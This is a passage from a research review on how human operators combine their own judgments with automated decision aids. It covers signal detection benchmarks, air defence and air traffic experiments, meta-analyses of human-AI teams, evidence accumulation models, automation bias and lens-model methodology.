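The combined d′ for this operator and aid is √(2.95² + 1.99²) = 3.56, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 96%. The aid alone makes seven errors in a hundred cases, and the pair could make fewer than four.

As with estimates on a scale, shared errors reduce the benefit of combining. If the errors in the two sources of evidence correlated at 0.5, the best combination would be right only 93.4% of the time. At a correlation of about 0.67, which is the ratio of the two sensitivities, the operator would add nothing.

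The benefit also shrinks if the aid gives only its verdict, without the strength of the evidence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much an operator can gain from such an aid, again assuming unrelated errors. If both have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3, compared with 1.41 if the aid also gave the strength of the evidence. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the operator a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 2.06, barely more than the aid alone.

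To get the most from a yes-or-no aid, the operator should move their own cutoff according to its verdict, by an amount that depends on how often the aid is right. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment, gives the formulas. In the example, when hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common, the operator should lower the cutoff by 1.30 standard deviations after a "hostile" verdict and raise it by the same amount after a "friendly" one. The operator then overrules the aid only when their own evidence against it is strong, and the pair is right 94.6% of the time.

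An operator who cannot tell strong evidence from weak has no basis for choosing which verdicts to overrule, and can do no better than the aid's 93%. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) uses a simple probability analysis to reach a similar conclusion, that users who cannot tell when they or the aid are likely to be wrong would do better to routinely accept or ignore the advice than to weigh it up.

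Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when operators move the cutoff by the wrong amount. An operator who trusts a weak aid too much can do worse than they would alone. If the operator trusts a strong aid too little, the pair does worse than the aid alone. Pairs are safest when the operator and the aid have similar sensitivities, because performance then drops little even if one of them makes all the decisions.

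### People working with a 93% reliable aid

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with benchmarks of this kind. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in each image. Each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. In the cover story, participants were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral with an aid that tested the samples chemically.

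The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, a figure participants knew. The computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots, so the aid's errors were unrelated to the participants' errors, and combining their judgments could bring its full benefit. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a verdict and a rating of its strength, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the verdict. After 100 practice images, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and found out after every image whether they had been right. In the third experiment, participants also earned points.

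Bartlett and McCarley calculated what each participant could have achieved under seven strategies. The table's third column applies each strategy to the operator and aid from the previous example. The last column gives the average distance between participants' actual sensitivity and the strategy's prediction, across all three experiments.

| Strategy | What the person does | d′ in the example | Participants' shortfall |
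|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds both strengths of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 3.56 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Adds them with equal weights | 3.49 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Moves their cutoff by the right amount after each verdict | 3.22 | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both judges do | 3.06 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive judge | 2.95 | 0.29 |
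| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.86 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Follows the aid in half of disagreements | 2.40 | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to about 90% and their d′ by 0.54 on average. But they would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed the aid, and close to 96% of the time if they had optimally weighted its advice and their own judgment. They achieved about half of the possible improvement. Only the coin-flip strategy did clearly worse than the participants.

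Participants' sensitivity was closest to the prediction for probability matching, but judging by their pattern of responses after each verdict, they were probably not using that strategy. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers can still use this prediction to estimate roughly how well people will perform with an aid.

The strength ratings seem to have made no difference to how much the aid helped. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings, and by 0.55 in the one without. Yet the ratings were very informative. A verdict rated 2.14 had a 99.8% chance of being right, while one rated 0.2 had only a 65% chance. Participants knew that higher ratings were more reliable, but not by how much. They could have gained a lot from a crude rule, such as accepting the aid's verdict when the rating was high and relying on their own judgment when it was low. Weighting errors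 can't explain much of the shortfall, since equal weights would have been almost as good as the best ones.

The participants were mostly young adults from an Australian university who looked at dots for about 45 minutes, and professionals might do better. But a more realistic task did not bring people closer to the best possible combination. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searched X-ray images of luggage for knives with a 93% reliable aid. Their performance was closest to the coin flip, and it stayed much the same whether the aid's result came before or after the image and whether knives were rare or common.

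People also seem to work less efficiently with aids than with each other. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people working with an aid whose d′ was 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators.

The shortfall depends on the quality of the aid. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task among 127 participants. Participants fell furthest short of the best strategy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. An aid can help most in these conditions, but participants did not increase their reliance on it enough.

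### An aircraft cue that the computer lacked

In the dot experiments, the aid was usually the better judge. An older air defence study looked at the opposite case, in which people knew something important that the computer did not. In the early 1980s, operators of the US Army's HAWK missile system made almost all identifications of aircraft themselves, while in the newer Patriot system the computer made almost all of them. In *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) tested arrangements between these two on 24 people from schools and universities in northern Virginia.

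Participants had to shoot down hostile aircraft and spare friendly ones. They and the computer both had four cues, each correct 60% of the time. Participants also had a fifth cue, the side of the screen an aircraft was on, which was correct 76% of the time. The computer did not use this cue. The instructions mentioned where the hostile and friendly bases were, but participants had to learn from experience how reliable the cue was.

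Given these probabilities, the computer would identify 65% of aircraft correctly by going with the majority of its four cues and guessing when they were tied. A person using only the fifth cue would be right 76% of the time, and the best use of all five cues would raise that to 77%. The computer could therefore save work for someone who had learned the fifth cue, but it could barely improve their accuracy.

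The main analysis covered only ties, when two of the computer's cues indicated "hostile" and two indicated "friendly". In a tie, the best response was to follow the fifth cue. The table shows how often participants did so under three arrangements, with 6 or 15 aircraft on the screen at once. The computer alone would have matched the fifth cue 50% of the time.

| Aircraft on screen | Person identifies every aircraft | Computer identifies all, person can reverse it | Computer leaves ties to the person |
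|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| 15 | 61.3% | 64.5% | 70.9% |

Participants did better than the computer in every condition but still missed much of the possible benefit. They followed the cue in 74.6% of ties, which makes about 63% of their identifications in ties correct. That is halfway between the computer's 50% and the 76% they could have reached by always following the cue.

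With six aircraft on the screen, how the work was divided between participants and the computer made no significant difference. With fifteen, participants did significantly better when the computer left the ties to them than when they had to identify every aircraft. They also did better than when they could reverse the computer's decisions, but this difference was less certain (p = 0.074). When the computer flagged the ties, participants apparently had time to look at the cue that mattered.

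However, a computer can flag only the gaps it can detect. When three of its cues agreed and one did not, it made the identification itself. It was right only 42% of the time if the fifth cue contradicted those three, but it could not detect these cases. An operator who handled all the ties perfectly and left everything else to the computer would be right about 74% of the time overall, three percentage points below the best possible result. Ties were the cases where a person could help most, so the figures in the table overstate the benefit across all aircraft.

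### Combining judgments that people make separately

If people handle advice badly, an organisation could collect their judgments before they see any advice and combine them with the aid's by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines one such rule, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

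The researchers applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions in two datasets, and doctors judged video clips of colonoscopies in two more. The others covered the tone of beer and book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, the truth of news headlines, and whether offenders would be rearrested. Each dataset contained decisions made with and without the AI's advice, so the researchers could pair up unaided people, apply the rule to their answers, and compare its accuracy with that of people who had received advice.

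The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. Some of the studies also tested advice with explanations. The tree did better in 11 of those 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three, all from the hotel reviews. Unaided people were right about those reviews only 51% of the time, so they were poor at breaking ties.

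Berger and colleagues explain the difference with a model of advice-taking. Let p be the person's accuracy and q the AI's. When the two disagree, let A be the chance that the person accepts advice that is correct, and B the chance that they accept advice that is wrong. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, their accuracy with advice is:

p·q + p·(1 − q)·(1 − B) + (1 − p)·q·A

The three terms cover cases where both are right, where only the person is right and rejects the advice, and where only the AI is right and the person accepts its advice. In the tree, a second person with the same accuracy settles the disagreements, so p takes the place of both 1 − B and A:

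p·q + p·(1 − q)·p + (1 − p)·q·p

Across the datasets, people who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their first answer. They switched in only 34% of cases where the AI was right, and kept their answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. In signal detection terms, their d′ for telling good advice from bad was only about 0.43, and they had a strong bias against changing their minds. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but opposed it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Siding with the AI more often still improved accuracy overall, because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. The model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

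These figures also show a limit of the method. People tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, but the formula for the tree assumes that their errors are unrelated to the AI's, so that a tie-breaker would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. On the averages above, people with advice get about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements right. The tree gets about 21, but so would following the AI every time. In the datasets where people with advice did better than the AI alone, though, the tree did better still.

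The tree also used more labour in this comparison. It required a second person in from 22% of cases (book reviews) to 49% (hotel reviews), whereas the advised person worked alone. A fairer test would give the advised group a second opinion just as often. Whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra labour depends on the workplace. An air defence crew, for example, may have no time to consult anyone.

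### Results from hundreds of experiments

Meta-analyses of human–AI performance find the same pattern, so it isn't limited to the dot task and the ten datasets. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with conventional rather than generative AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights that the result depended on which of the two was better. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when they were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

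Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone now have a version of their analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never test the AI by itself. Removing outliers reduces it to 0.20.

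The new analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 figures are closer to the case of an operator with an alerting system. The similar results suggest that the problem is not limited to one kind of technology. Both analyses also use an easier standard than the benchmarks above, because they compare the operator and aid together with the better of the two working alone. A pair that only matched the better one would score zero, even if the best combination of their judgments would have been much more accurate.

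Explaining the AI's advice adds only a little to the benefit of AI support, according to *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis. The benefit of explanations may depend on whether people can check the AI against the right answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they went along. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases with no practice. With explanations but no feedback, the combination scored 0.31 standard deviations below whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, though the range of uncertainty included zero.

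No study in that set directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Feedback was not enough for Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who learned the right answer after every image and had a hundred images for practice but still did worse than the aid they were using.

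## How does an aid's advice enter the operator's decision?

Bartlett and McCarley's participants were less accurate than the aid that advised them, but their answers do not show what went wrong on each image. Some may have decided before they took in the advice, and others may have followed it after a glance at the dots. A lens model cannot distinguish these cases because it relates the information on the display to the final judgment. The operator's weight on the aid, w, could be the same whether they decided in one second or ten.

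### A race between two answers

Evidence accumulation models describe the process over time. They predict both what people choose and how long they take. Suppose a controller has to decide whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other. In a common version, the linear ballistic accumulator, evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, each at a steady rate. The controller gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first, after:

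response time = (threshold − starting level) / rate + t0

Here t0 is the time needed to take in the display and press a key. The rates vary from case to case, so the wrong answer sometimes wins. In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) explain that the rate depends on how clear the information is and how much attention the person gives it. The threshold measures caution, and a lower threshold for one answer than for the other is a bias towards that answer. A controller under time pressure might lower both thresholds to respond faster, and lower the one for "conflict" further to avoid missing a conflict.

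An aid's advice can slow the build-up of evidence for the answer it contradicts, which researchers call inhibition. The aid then acts as an adviser, since the controller still needs evidence from the aircraft to reach either threshold. Advice can also speed up the build-up for the answer it recommends, which they call excitation. The advice itself then counts as evidence, and a strong enough effect could trigger a response from a controller who had learned nothing from the aircraft.

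The table shows both effects with invented rates. Each threshold is 2 units above the starting level, the rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the advice changes one rate by 0.2. The last column gives the time the correct answer takes to reach its threshold at its average rate, excluding t0.

| Advice | Rate for correct answer | Rate for wrong answer | Accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
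| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 87% | 2.0 |
| Correct, inhibition | 1.0 | 0.4 | 96% | 2.0 |
| Correct, excitation | 1.2 | 0.6 | 96% | 1.7 |
| Wrong, inhibition | 0.8 | 0.6 | 71% | 2.5 |
| Wrong, excitation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 71% | 2.0 |

Inhibition and excitation have the same effect on accuracy here, so a researcher who recorded only the answers could not tell them apart. Response times would distinguish them, because excitation makes operators quicker to agree with the aid, while inhibition makes them slower to disagree. Wrong advice causes just as many errors even when the aid acts only as an adviser.

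### Air traffic experiments

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted such a model to the decisions of 24 people, mostly students. Participants watched two aircraft at the same altitude fly towards an intersection and had eight seconds to decide whether the aircraft would pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. Each participant made 2,400 decisions over two days, half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The aid's advice appeared beside each aircraft.

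With correct advice, participants were right 94% of the time, compared with 89% on matching cases without the aid. With wrong advice, accuracy fell to 73%. Correct answers took about two seconds in most conditions, but 2.48 seconds when the advice was wrong. This is close to the pattern for inhibition in the table. The fitted model was consistent with this. Inhibition was about 10 to 13 times its standard deviation, excitation was only two to three times its standard deviation, and thresholds hardly changed.

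By these figures, overall accuracy with the aid was about 92%, slightly better than the aid alone but short of the roughly 95% that the best use of its verdicts would have achieved. However, participants had a reason to be cautious about accepting the aid's advice. The scoring penalised accepting wrong advice so heavily that someone who accepted every recommendation would have earned no bonus. Participants did not know the exact formula, but the instructions warned them that this kind of mistake would carry the largest penalty.

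Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used the same kind of task to compare an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. As before, correct advice improved accuracy over working alone and wrong advice increased errors. When participants resisted wrong advice, they took longer to answer than on matching cases without an aid. The 75% aid affected choices and response times less than the 95% aid did, and participants trusted it less.

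According to the fitted model, participants in *Automated decision aids* mainly treated the 75% aid as an adviser, but took the 95% aid's advice directly as evidence. Participants who took more of the advice directly as evidence also reported more trust. This correlation suggests how trust could affect decisions, but it does not establish that trust came first, since participants might have come to trust the aid because they had got into the habit of following it.

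In a later tutorial, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) describe a general pattern in which people rely mostly on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable. This adjustment is sensible because better advice deserves more weight. But an operator who takes the advice directly as evidence needs less evidence from the aircraft before responding, and so has less chance of noticing that the aid is wrong.

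Advice could also affect the threshold. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked 46 people to agree or disagree with advice about whether X-rays showed a broken bone. The advice supposedly came from an AI system in one block and from other participants in another. People agreed with both equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer over the AI's advice. In the model, the delay came from a higher threshold, a sign of extra caution. The main results were the same in a second experiment, where the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists.

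All these models assume that evidence builds up in one continuous process. This may not be true of an operator who checks speed, reads the advice and then looks at heading. Boag and colleagues report that standard models nevertheless fit decisions lasting 2 to 10 seconds, and that the models still gave sensible results in simulations where the assumption was false. An air defence officer's decision after watching an aircraft for several minutes falls well outside that range.

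### When people do not look at the advice

Participants in the air traffic experiments could see the advice without asking for it. When operators have to ask, they may not do so. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe an aid that helped emergency doctors recognise heart disease. Once its use became optional, the doctors used it for only 2.8% of patients.

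Sieck and Arkes suspected that people neglect aids because they overrate their own judgment. In three experiments, participants predicted whether prospective jurors would support a terminally ill person's right to end their own life. The jurors were real survey respondents, each described by five cues, which were age, political party, alcohol use, attendance at religious services and views on premarital sex. Participants could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation that used the same cues. They knew that the equation had been right on 77% of the cases used to build it and might do slightly worse on new ones. It was right on 74% of the new cases.

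In the first experiment, participants later looked at the equation 30% of the time if they had received the right answers during an initial block of 120 cases, and 43% of the time if they had not. This difference was not statistically significant. Access to the equation raised accuracy from about 61% to 65%. Participants would have done better using only the best single cue, which was right 70% of the time.

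Afterwards, participants estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Their average estimates were 61% without feedback and 49% with it, but they had been right only about a quarter of the time. They still overestimated when they had learned the answer to each case, perhaps because nobody had added up the disagreements for them.

In the second experiment, some participants saw graphs of their confidence and accuracy, including a separate graph for the cases where they had disagreed with the equation. The graphs did not make them less overconfident. Another group had to stop every 40 cases and consider whether they had been right in at least half of their disagreements. They later consulted the equation more often, but were just as overconfident.

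In the third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback harder to ignore. After seeing their results, participants had to recall their average confidence and accuracy, and work out how far and in which direction to adjust their confidence. They then looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for participants without feedback. They were right 68% of the time instead of 64%, and their overconfidence fell from 10 percentage points to 6.

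The gap narrowed because participants became more accurate, while average confidence was 74% in both groups. Sieck and Arkes had expected this because people who see the equation's confident predictions may regain some confidence. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered confidence from about 75% to 71% and hardly affected accuracy. The results support the idea that overconfidence causes people to neglect aids. But even the improved group was still less accurate than the equation and greatly overestimated how often they were right when they disagreed with it.

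### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person acts on wrong advice. People with this bias can still do better overall with an aid than without one. In *Automation*, an early experiment, people with an aid were right 89% of the time and people without one 84%. But when the aid failed, it led people to make errors on events that people without it handled correctly 97% of the time.

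Military operators might be especially prone to automation bias because they have to act quickly, or less prone because of their training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst on most trials, and could change their answer.

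On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These appear to be percentages of all such trials, including those where the advice was correct. In a regression restricted to wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public.

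Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less susceptible to automation bias, and suggest that military education may help. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of education. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice trials correct, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The regression controlled for practice scores, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill.

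Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use algorithmic advice. The figure is probably too high. They say they analyzed only trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 trials for cadets are about as many as all the easy trials with AI advice would provide. If the analysis did include all of those trials, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer after correct advice would count as having rejected it.

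The advice was also wrong about half the time, because the experimenters varied its accuracy at random. On a two-way choice, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so participants lost nothing on average by ignoring it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well people resist bad advice than of how willingly they use a good aid. It also tested only errors of commission. A cadet who resists a wrong identification might still miss an aircraft that the system failed to flag.

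### A lens model of judging the aid

The cadets had to judge an adviser's quality from a short description. Operators face a similar problem with any new aid, because they have to infer its accuracy from cues. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which applies Brunswik's lens to this judgment. The criterion is the system's actual trustworthiness, the cues include its past errors or a certification label, and the judgment is its perceived trustworthiness.

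An accurate assessment depends on four conditions:

- Relevance: the cue has to be related to the system's actual trustworthiness.
- Availability: the person has to have access to the cue.
- Detection: the person has to notice it.
- Utilization: the person has to interpret it correctly and give it suitable weight.

The first two depend on the system and the last two on the person. Sieck and Arkes's participants had a relevant cue in their instructions, the equation's 77% success rate. If they read it, the failure was probably one of utilization, since they did not compare it with a realistic estimate of their own accuracy. In Seong and Bisantz's aircraft task, meta-information made relevant cues available, and trust then followed the aid's quality more closely.

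Schlicker and colleagues also describe how assessments spread between people. A certifier examines a system and issues a label, a manager buys the system because of the label, and an operator trusts it because the manager chose it. This resembles the hierarchical lens model, in which one judge's output becomes a cue for the next. The operator may think the certifier and the manager endorsed the system independently, when the manager only repeated the certifier's view. If the certifier was wrong, neither the manager nor the operator has separate evidence that could reveal the mistake.

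The model is a conceptual framework, and Schlicker and colleagues do not test it with an experiment. Applying the lens equation to it would require people to assess many different aids, because the criterion is now the quality of each aid. An experiment with one aid and hundreds of aircraft provides only one case.

### Trust ratings and appropriate reliance

Even an accurate assessment does not determine what an operator will do. Schlicker and colleagues propose that perceived stakes affect how trust influences behaviour, so someone who trusts an aid may still do the task themselves if a mistake would have serious consequences. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports an experiment in which participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions with advice from an aid. When more money was at risk, they paid to check the advice more often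 and rejected more of the wrong recommendations.

Trust ratings have predicted behaviour inconsistently. They were related to the direct use of advice in the comparison of 75% and 95% aids. In the earlier experiment with the 90% aid, which had only 24 participants, they were not significantly related to the benefits or harms of advice. West Point cadets and the public had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

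The answer can also depend on whether researchers compare different people or the same person at different times. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined how well people resolved aircraft conflicts that automation had missed. People who trusted the automation more than others did were neither better nor worse at this. But when a person's trust was one unit higher than usual for them, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve the conflict. If trust simply made people complacent, we would expect the opposite. People may both trust the automation more and perform better when they feel in control of the task.

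In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They adopt a definition from earlier research, in which appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They distinguish this from trust and from the amount of reliance. A person may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or distrust it but have no choice except to use it. They found that researchers still disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance, and that 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices.

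Suppose an aid makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. An operator who rejects its advice gives the other answer. The table compares three operators.

| Operator | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Accepts selectively | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80% |
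| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68% |

The selective operator and the random one accept the same amount of advice, but only the selective operator can tell good advice from bad. The operator who accepts everything is as accurate as the selective one without judging the advice. Neither the acceptance rate nor the final accuracy alone shows whether an operator relies on the aid appropriately, and all three operators might give the aid the same trust rating.

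Researchers can separate these operators by calculating d′, which measures how well an operator tells good advice from bad. The selective operator has a d′ of about 1.15, while the random one has a d′ of zero. Berger and colleagues calculated d′ in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which also reports c, a measure of the bias towards agreeing. Their experiment measured trust separately, with a questionnaire.

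However, if the aid is the better judge, an operator who cannot tell its good advice from its bad does best to accept all of it. Under the definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt, this operator does not rely on the aid appropriately, and an observer would count 20 cases of over-reliance in the example. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues similarly point out that individual decisions can count as misuse or disuse even when the operator is using the best possible strategy.

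## How far can the model's numbers be trusted?

Counts of accepted advice can mislead, and so can the lens model's correlations. The lens equation holds for any data, but the meaning of G, Rs and the weight on the aid depends on which cues and cases the analyst chose, and on whether a weighted sum describes the operator reasonably well.

### People who do not add up cues

A linear regression can make a non-linear rule look like inconsistency. Yoon and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing both regressions with a neural network, a program that can learn non-linear patterns. They used data from six students in Bass and Pritchett's air traffic experiment, with 45 judgments from each, all made before the students saw any automated advice.

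The regression used Bass and Pritchett's two cues, passing distance and noise, while the network used nine raw variables, grouped under speed, course and distance. For all six participants, the network's predictions correlated more closely with the judgments than the regression's did (p = 0.01 for the average difference). But the regression fitted the criterion significantly better. The researchers had expected the network to do better on both measures. They explain that the true probabilities came from a roughly linear relationship with the regression's two cues.

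The network's better fit to the judgments is weaker evidence of non-linear thinking than it looks, because the researchers tested each model on the same 45 trials they used to fit it. Seven of the network's nine variables changed from trial to trial. An ordinary regression on seven variables unrelated to the judgments would explain about 16% of the variance in 45 judgments by chance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.40. With two such variables, the correlation would be about 0.21. A network is more flexible than a regression and can fit even more noise. Testing both models on new trials would show how much of the network's advantage was real.

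The lens equation no longer holds with the network, so the analyst cannot split achievement into knowledge and consistency. The network's weights count how often each group of variables contributed to a prediction. They indicated that five of the six participants relied most on course information, but only the regression suggested that two participants read passing distance backwards. Yoon and colleagues note that their participants were less consistent than those in most lens model studies, and that the network may suit only a minority of tasks.

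Across many tasks, the linear model misses little of people's achievement. The 2007 working-paper version of *Determinants of linear judgment* covers 259 task environments, with averages of 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C. At these values, the second product in the lens equation adds only about 0.02 to achievement. Replacing people with linear models of their own judgments would raise average achievement from 0.55 to 0.64, although Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases could confirm the gain.

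These averages are less reassuring for trained operators. Karelaia and Hogarth usually assumed C was zero when a study gave no value for it, and many of the experiments used invented tasks with linear rules. C averaged 0.17 in environments with expert judges and 0.03 in those with novices. With the experts' other averages, the second product would add about 0.06, more than a tenth of their accuracy. C was also higher when people had to work out the cue values (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03), probably because people who worked them out used information that the analyst had not listed.

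Another problem arises when people change their weights from case to case. Kane and Broomell point out in *Applications of the bias-variance decomposition to human forecasting* that the lens model treats a forecaster's beliefs as fixed. Suppose an operator judges half the aircraft only by speed and the other half only by heading, perhaps because one reading is often unclear. If the two cues are uncorrelated, the regression gives each a weight of 0.5 and puts consistency at 0.71, even though the operator made no random errors. Brunswik considered this kind of substitution a central skill, but the standard analysis counts it as noise. An analyst who records which readings were available for each aircraft can fit the two halves separately.

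### When the aid's estimate is a weighted sum of the cues

Estimating the operator's weight on an aid becomes harder as the aid becomes more consistent, and is impossible if the aid is linear and perfectly consistent. This is a serious problem for the hybrid model because its aid uses the same cues as the operator.

Suppose there are two cues, speed (X1) and heading (X2), and the aid's estimate is exactly:

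Ym = 0.6·X1 + 0.4·X2

The operator's final judgment, leaving out random error, is:

Yh = c1·X1 + c2·X2 + w·Ym

Substituting the aid's rule gives:

Yh = (c1 + 0.6·w)·X1 + (c2 + 0.4·w)·X2

The regression can estimate the two totals in brackets, but there are three unknowns. If the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, all of these operators fit the data equally well:

| Operator | Direct weight on speed (c1) | Direct weight on heading (c2) | Weight on the aid (w) |
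|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gives the aid half the weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Copies the aid | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If an operator who copies the aid and one who ignores it make identical judgments for every aircraft, collecting more cases does not help tell them apart. Their judgments would differ only if the aid broke down, because then only the operator who copies it would go wrong.

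If the aid varies only a little independently of the cues, w can be estimated, but not precisely. Suppose an operator judges 100 aircraft with three cues, and the full regression explains 80% of the variance in those judgments. If the aid's consistency is 0.60, the margin of error for w is about ±0.11. At 0.95 it is ±0.29, and at 0.99 it is ±0.65, so an estimate of 0.5 could come from an operator who ignores the aid or from one who copies it.

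One remedy is to add random error to the aid's estimates in a simulator and look for the same error in the operator's judgments. Adding enough error to lower the aid's consistency from 0.99 to 0.90 would cut the margin from ±0.65 to about ±0.21. However, operators should rely less on a less accurate aid, and those who notice the errors may change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure.

The other remedy is to collect a judgment before the advice and another after it, as Bass and Pritchett did. The analyst then compares how far the operator moved with how far away the aid was:

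Yh − Ys = w·(Ym − Ys)

This works even if the aid is a perfect weighted sum, as long as the operator's first judgments differ from the aid's.

However, it can also show reliance on the aid where there is none. The earlier operator had a linear knowledge of 0.75 and a consistency of 0.80. If this operator ignores a perfectly consistent aid with the correct weights and judges each aircraft afresh the second time, with new random errors, the analysis will give a w of about 0.45. This happens because a first judgment that was too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which is usually closer to the aid's. In practice, people remember their first answer, so the effect should be smaller. An experimenter can measure it by asking for a second judgment on some aircraft without showing any advice.

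None of this affects achievement, which is calculated without regression. Seong and Bisantz's finding that information about the aid improved performance therefore does not depend on separating the aid from the cues.

### A high correlation with the wrong answers

Achievement does not register a constant error, such as rating every aircraft too high. Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, recommend a measure that Murphy developed in 1988 to assess weather forecasts. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between judgment and truth, and compares the operator with someone who always gives the average true value:

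skill = 1 − MSE(operator) / MSE(always the average)

Perfect judgments score 1, constant use of the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

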